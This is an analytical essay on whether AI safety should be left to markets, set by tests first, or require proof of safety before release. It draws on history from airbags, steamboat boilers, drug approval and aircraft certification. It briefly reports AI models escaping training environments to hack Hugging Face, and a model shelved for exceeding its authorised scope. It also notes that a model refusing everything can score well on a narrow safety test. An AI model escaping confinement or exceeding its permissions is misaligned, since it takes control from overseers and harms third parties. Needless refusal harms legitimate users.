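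A new rule in 1984 required carmakers to phase in passive restraints, either automatic belts or airbags, starting with 10 percent of 1987 models and reaching all 1990 models. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat-belt laws, but too few did. Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. Congress did not specifically require airbags until 1991, when it ordered them for all new cars by the 1998 model year.

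Hardly anyone chose airbags from 1974 to 1976, even though cars with airbags did not need the hated interlock. This looks like strong evidence that buyers did not want them, but the sales figures cannot rule out that General Motors did not try very hard to sell them. The company offered the option only on certain models, and there was also public controversy about whether airbags would hurt people sitting out of position.

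John Graham's 1989 history of the airbag attributed its return mainly to the market, saying that carmakers had come to see safety as part of customer satisfaction and sensed that people would pay more for it. Lee and colleagues dispute this, noting that Graham relied on interviews and that a later study with a similar conclusion relied on surveys. They collected 6,357 American patents on car safety from 1968 to 1998 and analysed them in the same way as the exhaust patents, using the estimated cost of safety equipment to measure regulatory pressure. Higher costs in one year were associated with significantly more airbag patents the next year, but not with significantly more seat belt patents.

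The difference makes sense because seat belts were already a mature product. But the cost measure includes front airbags, so it rises when carmakers install more of them for any reason. In the late 1980s, carmakers could have complied by installing automatic belts instead, so part of the rise probably reflects what buyers wanted.

The patent dates don't settle the question either. American firms patented unusually heavily in safety until 1972 and again from 1986 to 1990, even after Lee and colleagues allowed for foreign patenting. The later period followed the 1984 rule, but it was also when an airbag market finally appeared. American firms patented less in this field when foreign carmakers held more of the market, which does not fit the expectation that competition produces safety. The researchers admit, however, that market share is a crude measure of competition.

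The history fits a mix of the two sides' explanations better than either one alone. The 1984 rule required carmakers to install some kind of automatic protection, and buyers' preferences help explain why they chose airbags over cheaper automatic belts. Graham is probably right about that choice. It is much less clear that carmakers would have offered airbags so widely by 1990 if the law had required nothing, especially since the early research and road tests took place under the threat of a mandate.

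Early airbag deaths, unlike the sales figures, support the worry about premature rules. NHTSA's crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and stopping such a person at 30 miles per hour takes a powerful airbag. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many of them among children and small adults, to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. In 1997 the agency changed the test so that carmakers could use weaker airbags. It estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, so the requirement did far more good than harm. But even a rule that leaves the design open can lead engineers to a dangerous design if the test doesn't account for some of the people the product will affect.

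### Android's safer code

Software offers a clearer success for voluntary adoption. Many of the worst security flaws in phones are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Attackers can use these flaws to steal data or take control of the phone. In the older languages C and C++, programmers have to avoid these mistakes themselves. A newer language, Rust, automatically checks code before it runs and rejects most of them.

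Around 2019, Google began to write more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust and other memory-safe languages, though no law required it. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

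Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Engineers gradually find and fix the flaws in code that people use, so new code has the most flaws. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Writing only the new parts in a safer language therefore removed most of the problem, and cost far less than rewriting everything.

Switching from C++ to Rust also saved engineers time. Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that engineers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25 percent less time reviewing them. Google was reporting on its own product, and its teams may have chosen Rust for easier tasks. Even so, the company had a good reason to continue, because it pays for both the engineers and the repairs.

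Supporters of the market expect safety to spread this way, and cheaper batteries have helped electric cars in a similar way. But Google was adopting a technique that already worked, since a stable version of Rust had been available since 2015. AI developers have no such technique for several of the properties in dispute.

### Which kinds of AI safety do buyers want?

Zuckerberg's argument works best for safety that benefits the buyer. A company that uses an AI agent to answer customers wants the agent to follow instructions, get facts right and keep customer records private. The company will notice many of the failures, and it can switch to another supplier.

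Other kinds of safety mainly protect third parties. When a model refuses to help make a weapon, it protects people who have probably never used the model. The customer gets nothing from the refusal, and a legitimate researcher refused by mistake is worse off. A model that did exactly what every user asked would satisfy Zuckerberg's test but would also be very useful to criminals.

Some properties fall into both groups. Most companies want an agent to stay within its permissions so it doesn't delete their files. But if the agent breaks into somebody else's computer to finish a task sooner, the buyer may see only that it finished quickly.

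Harm can also happen before a product has buyers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Huang's advice not to release an unsafe product would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still working on the models. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026), he later said that such labs should shut down. But buyers cannot enforce this, because they cannot see what happens inside a lab.

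Zuckerberg's answer to harm that buyers don't notice is liability. If victims can sue, a company has to treat their losses as its own. Liability depends on the law, so this is not quite an argument for leaving safety to the market. It also works only if victims can prove what caused their losses and the company can afford to pay. A company worth $500 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $500 billion.

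Compensation can also come long after a product has spread. A few weeks before his post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. If the states were right, the products' popularity was part of the problem, and users' choices did not correct it.

Some accidents also happen despite good incentives. Infobae mentions the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software caused computer failures in 2024 that disrupted thousands of flights. Many of the people who missed their flights had never heard of the company. CrowdStrike had a strong commercial reason to be reliable, because it sells protection to businesses.

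### What insurers and customers pay for

In theory, insurers could make developers pay for risks to strangers by charging less for safer systems. The Financial Times's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes one of the first policies of this kind, from the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London. It can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. An insurer can price this risk because it can test the chatbot and count the errors. Most of the benefit goes to the company that uses the chatbot.

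Larger insurers have been more cautious. The same newspaper's *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once.

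Insurance spreads independent losses over many customers. If thousands of companies use the same model, a single fault can affect all of them on the same day. The frontier AI harms that worry people most are also rare or unprecedented, so insurers have no record from which to calculate a premium. Insurers will probably reward reliability well before they reward protection against a catastrophe, and policy exclusions may leave the largest risks with the public.

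The evidence on customers is thinner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long presented itself as safety-conscious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Its success shows that a reputation for caution does not have to ruin a company, but not that customers pay for caution, because they may simply think Claude is better at their work.

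### The race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of how one company can use the market to make others safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and says the aim is for AI companies to compete on safety. The theory does not depend only on paying customers, since AI companies also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, many of whom care about safety.

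In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei described how competition for employees can spread responsible practices. Many people joined Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, those companies almost always became more interested in adopting the practice. He said that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

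This could spread safety measures that buyers of the product never ask for, which fills a gap in Zuckerberg's argument. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't say how many of its practices others copied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, says applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

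Competitors can copy a safety announcement faster than they can copy the practice. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Within days, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said OpenAI would do something similar. But according to Mowshowitz, neither company has given evaluators everything the promise implied, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Job applicants may not be able to tell whether a company has done what it announced.

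Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to build more powerful AI if it wants others to follow its example. This encourages competitors to move faster too. He argues that speeding up the race is a poor trade if the practices at the "top" are still inadequate. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how fast the industry would move without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

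Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. He warned in September that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom, and in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also said liability alone could not ensure safety, and asked for legislation as well.

### Will companies hold back on their own?

Huang's version of the market view requires companies to stop when they are not confident in a product. Two decisions in 2026 point in different directions.

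In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

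As with carmakers in the 1960s, a company that acts alone may only lose customers to a less careful one. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, but it makes the promise weakest when several companies are closely matched, which is also when each is most tempted to cut corners. If even a company that wants safety to be a selling point will not promise to stop on its own, others are unlikely to.

OpenAI's decision in September is better evidence for Huang. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, the income from a new product in a very competitive market, although no regulator had ordered it to.

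The decision is weaker evidence about safety that buyers don't value, because customers also want an agent that respects its limits. It also came after the summer's hacks, when support for regulation was growing. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for the public, concern for its customers or worry about what Congress would do after another accident, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Carmakers' early work on airbags is hard to interpret for the same reason.

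Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research the next one, and moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. These steps demand more of the company than a statement of principle, but they are consistent with the weaker policy of February, since a six-week delay hurts a leading company less than one that is behind.

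Companies could reduce this cost by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law may forbid such an agreement. Thomas reports that Amodei asked for permission to coordinate, and that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations. The antitrust case over carmakers' pollution controls gives his suspicion some support.

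Amodei still opposes a complete halt. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he writes that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained how the company would find out it was wrong.

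## Build the tests first, then the mandate

Companies and regulators can discover that they were wrong about a product's safety only if they can test it. Some people therefore think governments should develop tests before they write requirements. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made this case in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Science, Standards, Laws*. He argued that research should come first because it leads to better technical standards, which lawmakers can then use to write better laws.

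Ball's model is the regulation of car brakes. Federal standards require, for example, that a light vehicle can make five stops from 60 miles per hour while slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second. If the brakes fail on a well-maintained car, rules like this help a court decide whether the manufacturer is to blame. As far as Ball knows, no American law simply forbids making a car that kills people.

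Ball doubted that anyone could write a comparable rule for an AI model, because researchers knew too little about how models work, how people use them and how they fail. He feared that a law punishing developers for harm would therefore treat any misuse as the developer's fault. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets measurement standards, to work out the tests with researchers and industry, so that lawmakers could then require companies to pass them. The European Union passed its AI Act before finishing the supporting technical standards, which are running late.

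Ball's worry is reasonable. A court sent back the 1970 airbag rule after finding that different laboratories could get different results. But courts can judge carelessness without a technical standard. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick responsible for a defective wheel, about 50 years before federal car safety standards existed. Ball accepts that courts will do some of this for AI, but objects that they are slow and have to wait for plausible evidence of harm.

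### Will the evidence arrive by itself?

The option-value argument supports waiting for tests only if waiting produces information. In the earlier example of a $1 billion rule, waiting was cheaper if a real hazard would do less than $9 billion of harm, but that assumed a year was certain to settle the question. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the year will settle it, and the government will adopt the rule anyway if it learns nothing, the threshold falls to $900 million.

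*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the companies that hold the information will not volunteer it, because they have little reason to. In 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court.

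Past evidence can also mislead people about disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those flights made engineers too confident.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. This is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and they themselves describe its supporters as a diverse group.

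Their own proposal separates process rules from substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems. They concede that weak scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these help produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one.

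Some of these measures still face the testing problem. A developer that must assess its own model but may choose the method can choose one that makes the model look safe. Labelling AI-generated content is a requirement on the product itself, and it depends on labels that survive copying and editing. But registration and incident reports need no agreed safety test, so the lack of one is a poor reason to delay them.

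Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies publish rough risk practices before the science is mature and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk partly because they study a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core. To estimate the risk that AI will help someone build a weapon, an analyst would have to consider many kinds of weapon and user, and the models that matter most may not exist yet. Karnofsky thinks mature methods could take decades, so he finds it unattractive to either halt AI or leave it unregulated until then.

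Karnofsky's main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises to add certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Google DeepMind called its 2024 version exploratory and said it expected to change it. Karnofsky suggests critics should worry less about the lack of rigour in these early documents and more about whether companies keep revising them and resolve the open questions.

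This approach also lets a company revise a promise to make it easier to keep, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Voluntary practices are a good way to learn what works, but they don't stop a company from abandoning the ones that turn out to be expensive.

Ball and Casper's group differ mainly about timing on detailed limits for AI models. Both want more research, and both accept that such limits may have to wait for it. Their substantive disagreement is over who should have to produce the evidence. Ball relies on scientific research, government support for it and cooperation with industry, while Casper and colleagues would compel companies to disclose what they know. Ball's essay does not specifically oppose reporting duties, but his advice not to rush into legislation would probably delay them too. Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because a reporting duty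 is a fairly light burden and raises the chance that the government will learn something during a year of waiting.

### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats are an early case for comparing both positions. Congress paid for research, then passed a safety law without a usable test, and later passed another law with one. Boats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on high-pressure steam, and their boilers often exploded. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. Congress did not regulate, but the House of Representatives told the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury funded experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts.

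According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran careful experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a common belief that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

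In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave no criteria for a safe one. Inspectors' only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could not find most weaknesses by looking.

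The law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from becoming an inspector. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article on lessons for AI, points out that this left few qualified candidates, because people who understood steamboats tended to go into the business. Governments that want to hire AI testers have a similar problem.

Congress also tried liability. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

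The law of 1852 gave inspectors, who were now paid by the government, a proper test. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its normal working level. Water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without a violent explosion. The law also capped working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case and introduced licences for engineers.

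The table below combines Langlois and colleagues' annual estimates for boiler explosions on the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None until July 1838 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 law | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 1852 law | 2 | 28 |

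Travel had been getting safer before either law, so the laws may not account for all of the improvement in these figures. Engineers were gradually improving the boilers and the equipment around them. One important device was a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened.

To separate the laws' effects from this trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression controlling for time, the age of the fleet and crowding on the boats. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate was between a fifth and three-fifths of what the earlier trend predicted, depending on the year. They found no significant effect when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the law's starting date, which supports a change around 1852. But they had only 36 years of data, and better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same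 time, so the law may explain only part of the drop.

This history supports Ball's claim that a rule needs a test. The 1838 inspections were a process requirement, and they achieved little because nobody had defined what a boiler had to withstand. The history gives less support to the idea that good science will lead to good standards if governments wait. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments two years before the 1838 law, but it printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and the people who ran the boats remained confused about why boilers exploded. Roughly 1,500 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852. A pressure test in the first law would probably have saved many of them.

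Scientific advice did not always lead to good equipment either. After the 1852 law, the Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure of scientific technology.

Even a good test needs enforcement. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Local officials had applied the 1852 law unevenly, and in 1871 Congress put inspections under a central authority.

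### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking, or AEB, detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all new cars in the United States promised to make it standard by September 2022. The promise largely worked. In November 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said almost all new light vehicles had AEB, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

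But the promise did not require very good brakes. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a test at 25, and the companies made no commitment about pedestrians. In 2021 Congress ordered the government to set a minimum standard for crash-avoidance technology.

NHTSA's 2024 rule demanded much more than most existing systems could do. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that by September 2029 a car would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. It would also have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

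Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, but the agency left it largely unchanged. Their trade group called this "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers, and it sued in January 2025. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, the group argued that the 62-mile-per-hour requirement was unrealistic. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* replied that NHTSA had already shown the standard was feasible and had still given companies five years to meet it. The court paused the case in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule.

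On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. Morrison said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA was concerned that manufacturers would be unable to certify their cars and so to sell them legally. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

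Those results show that the standard is difficult, but not that carmakers would have missed it in 2029. A 2025 model reached buyers about four years before the deadline, and a technology-forcing rule is supposed to require more than today's cars can do. NHTSA's better argument is that companies make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from safety campaigners calling the extension an "unnecessary delay." They found it especially puzzling because the government was also trying to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

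AEB comes about as close to Ball's order as any real case, since the technology was already in use and engineers knew how to test it before NHTSA wrote the rule. The two sides still fought over how strict the rule should be and when it should apply, but tests made the dispute more useful by showing which tasks current cars fail. Carmakers have also used the tests to argue for more time. In 2025 NHTSA postponed stricter safety ratings by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published its procedures for the pedestrian tests.

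A braking test also has to count unnecessary stops. Truck drivers told regulators that existing systems sometimes braked for the shadow of a bridge. A test that counted only collisions would favour a system that stopped too often. Similarly, an AI safety test that included only dangerous requests would favour a model that refused everything.

### How to build tests faster

Ball expected that full technical standards for AI could take years. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes speeding up the work by having governments create a market for private regulators. The government would decide what results AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to pursue them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the results. The government would supervise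 the regulators and could remove those that failed.

Clark and Hadfield use the example of commercial drones. An attacker might fool a drone's AI with deliberately misleading images, so a government could set a maximum rate of accidents caused by such attacks. Private regulators would then develop tests and monitoring methods, and a drone company would choose among the regulators. This differs from self-regulation because the government sets the target and the drone company cannot weaken it.

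Private regulators are attractive mainly because they could pay for expertise that governments struggle to afford. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion.

The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Steamboat inspectors who lived on owners' fees had a reason to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield discuss a more recent example, the credit rating agencies involved in the 2008 financial crisis, but they believe good market design can reduce this risk. They cite private certification of medical devices as a more encouraging example.

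Supervision works only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. With drones, it can compare their accident records if accidents are common enough. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every regulator will have a perfect record until one fails, so the government would need to judge their tests directly. That is hard because current AI tests are limited. Regulatory markets could therefore improve tests for common failures fairly quickly, but would help less with the harms that worry people most.

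Governments can also reward companies for safety work before they require it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing for companies with good safety records, and prizes. Arbel argues that these measures are realistic when Congress is reluctant to pass mandates, and would improve later ones. The research could produce tests, and courts could treat the best companies' practices as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

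Arbel's model for the tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the credit gave them a reason to spend more of it on diseases they had neglected. Arbel thinks AI companies have a similar problem. He says OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured, then gave the team 1 to 2 percent.

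Arbel also suggests a tax credit for customers who buy certified safe AI, perhaps worth 10 percent of the price. This could create demand for safety that buyers would not otherwise pay for, but the certificate would have to cover properties such as resistance to deception, for which reliable tests do not yet exist. He would start with basic criteria and update them once or twice a year. A credit for research makes more sense as a first step, because it could help develop the tests that certification needs.

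Even a research credit requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. Arbel acknowledges that models' scores on many safety tests rise as the models become more capable, so a company could claim the credit for work that mainly makes its products more powerful. He proposes audits, and argues that the credits would be too small to justify an elaborate fraud. But a company could simply relabel research it already planned to do, which takes no elaborate fraud, and the public would then pay for work that would have happened anyway. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for specific results that others can check, such as a published test that independent laboratories have reproduced.

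## No release until safety is shown

A tax credit can encourage a company to look for a safety test, but the company can keep selling its product whether or not anyone finds one. The most restrictive view is that when a failure could be catastrophic, the maker should have to prove that its product is safe before anyone uses it. If nobody knows how to prove that, holders of this view think the product should not be released until someone does.

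Supporters of this rule favor it partly because some mistakes can't be undone. A carmaker can recall cars with weak brakes and compensate the people who were injured, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Supporters also think the maker should have to produce the evidence because it knows the product best and earns the profit. If the government has to prove danger instead, a company benefits from not examining its product too closely.

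The usual legal form is pre-market approval, under which a company may not sell a product until it has shown an authority that the product meets a safety standard. Keeping a product off the market this way is much easier when no customers or workers depend on it yet. Technology-forcing mandates work differently when no company can meet the standard. The 1970 exhaust law also barred the sale of cars that failed, but officials postponed the deadlines rather than shut down the car industry. Under other mandates, companies that miss the standard only pay a fine.

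This also changes what a company gains by claiming the task is impossible. A carmaker that convinced Congress could win an extension, but a drug company that says nobody can show its drug is safe gives the regulator a reason to refuse approval.

### Drugs after 1962

American drug law is the best-known test of this approach. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object, normally within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this law to hold up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in other countries.

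Congress responded with the amendments of 1962, which ended automatic approval when the FDA did not object. The FDA now had to approve each new drug before it went on sale, and the company had to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Thalidomide is an odd argument for requiring proof that a drug works, because it was an effective sedative and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

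In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects of the amendments. Using data from before 1962, he modeled how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year from 1963 to 1970, but the actual average was about 16. Peltzman blamed the amendments for essentially the whole gap. Even after counting the benefit of fewer useless drugs, he thought the amendments hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines would have.

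Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before the law passed, after a peak in the late 1950s, perhaps because chemists had already made the easiest discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the stricter rules, those rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a much smaller effect than Peltzman's method implies.

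Critics also replied that Peltzman had counted drugs without giving enough weight to how useful they were. FDA officials said the number of medically important new drugs had stayed fairly steady. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had let through under the pre-1962 law, it eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman, by contrast, saw little sign that ineffective drugs had been a serious problem before 1962.

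Neither side could measure any disasters the amendments prevented. A drug as harmful as thalidomide is rare, so eight years without another one is weak evidence that the new rules were responsible. This is a serious gap when applying the result to AI, where the rule's main purpose is to prevent a rare disaster.

Drug companies also had a safe way to collect the evidence. They could give a drug to a few volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, and stop if something went wrong. AI developers test in stages too, but a model that can break into other computers may do harm during training, before its developer seeks approval to release it.

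### Why aircraft are easier to approve

Aircraft makers also need approval before they sell a new design. They must show that an airliner's wings can withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and that a full load of passengers can get out in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A failure that would cause a crash must be "extremely improbable", which American guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

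Nobody can test that last requirement by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate whether a design meets it, using the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from experience, and the number of parts that would have to fail together. An AI model has no comparable parts, so engineers can't calculate its failure rate this way.

The United States began to certify aircraft designs in 1927, more than 20 years after the first powered flight. By then engineers understood the basic tests, though many of today's requirements came later, often after crashes. Regulators could start before their methods were perfect because they already knew how to measure some things, and they learned partly from accidents that killed a limited number of people.

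Even mature safety tests can miss dangers if the authority relies too heavily on the company. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor.

### What the AI proposals demand

*'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development was the summer's attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks the Hugging Face hacks and Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation did the most to build support for action in Congress.

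The table below compares the main proposals, several of which followed these events. Superintelligence means AI that is better than people at essentially all intellectual work.

| Proposal | What it demands | What happens if nobody can meet the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support | Nobody may develop it |
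| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | No superintelligence, and comprehensive federal rules before other advanced development resumes | The ban is permanent in any case, and the pause continues until the rules exist |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Tests for four catastrophic risks, published reports and an outside evaluation | Options include fines, a block on new models and limits on existing ones |
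| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Safeguards that keep up with a model's capabilities | An agency can block training as well as release |
| Representative Ted Lieu's bill | Incident reports and a formal plan for responding to incidents | The response can go as far as a full shutdown |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | Minimum safety standards and an off switch that the AI cannot compromise | A court can stop further development, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |

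The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the October 2025 statement, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. But it specifies no test or authority for judging whether scientists agree, so it is more a statement of principle than a workable rule.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. Common Dreams reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently, even if a company could prove that its system was safe. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until the government writes rules, and a developer could not shorten that pause by presenting evidence of safety.

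Lieu's bill focuses on what happens after something goes wrong. According to the Hungarian news site Mandiner, companies would report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. These measures could limit the damage from a dangerous model, but the bill as described doesn't require companies to prove that a model is safe before they release it.

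### Anthropic's two versions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can react. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he held up aircraft regulation as an example to follow, with technical inspections before an AI model ships. The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay is more cautious than this comparison suggests.

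Anthropic (2026) proposes a law that would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Each would also have to engage an outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage, and the evaluator could publish disagreements with the company's conclusions.

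The framework then gives legislators options for stopping an unsafe model. In one version, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, too little access for the evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and it might have to go to court first.

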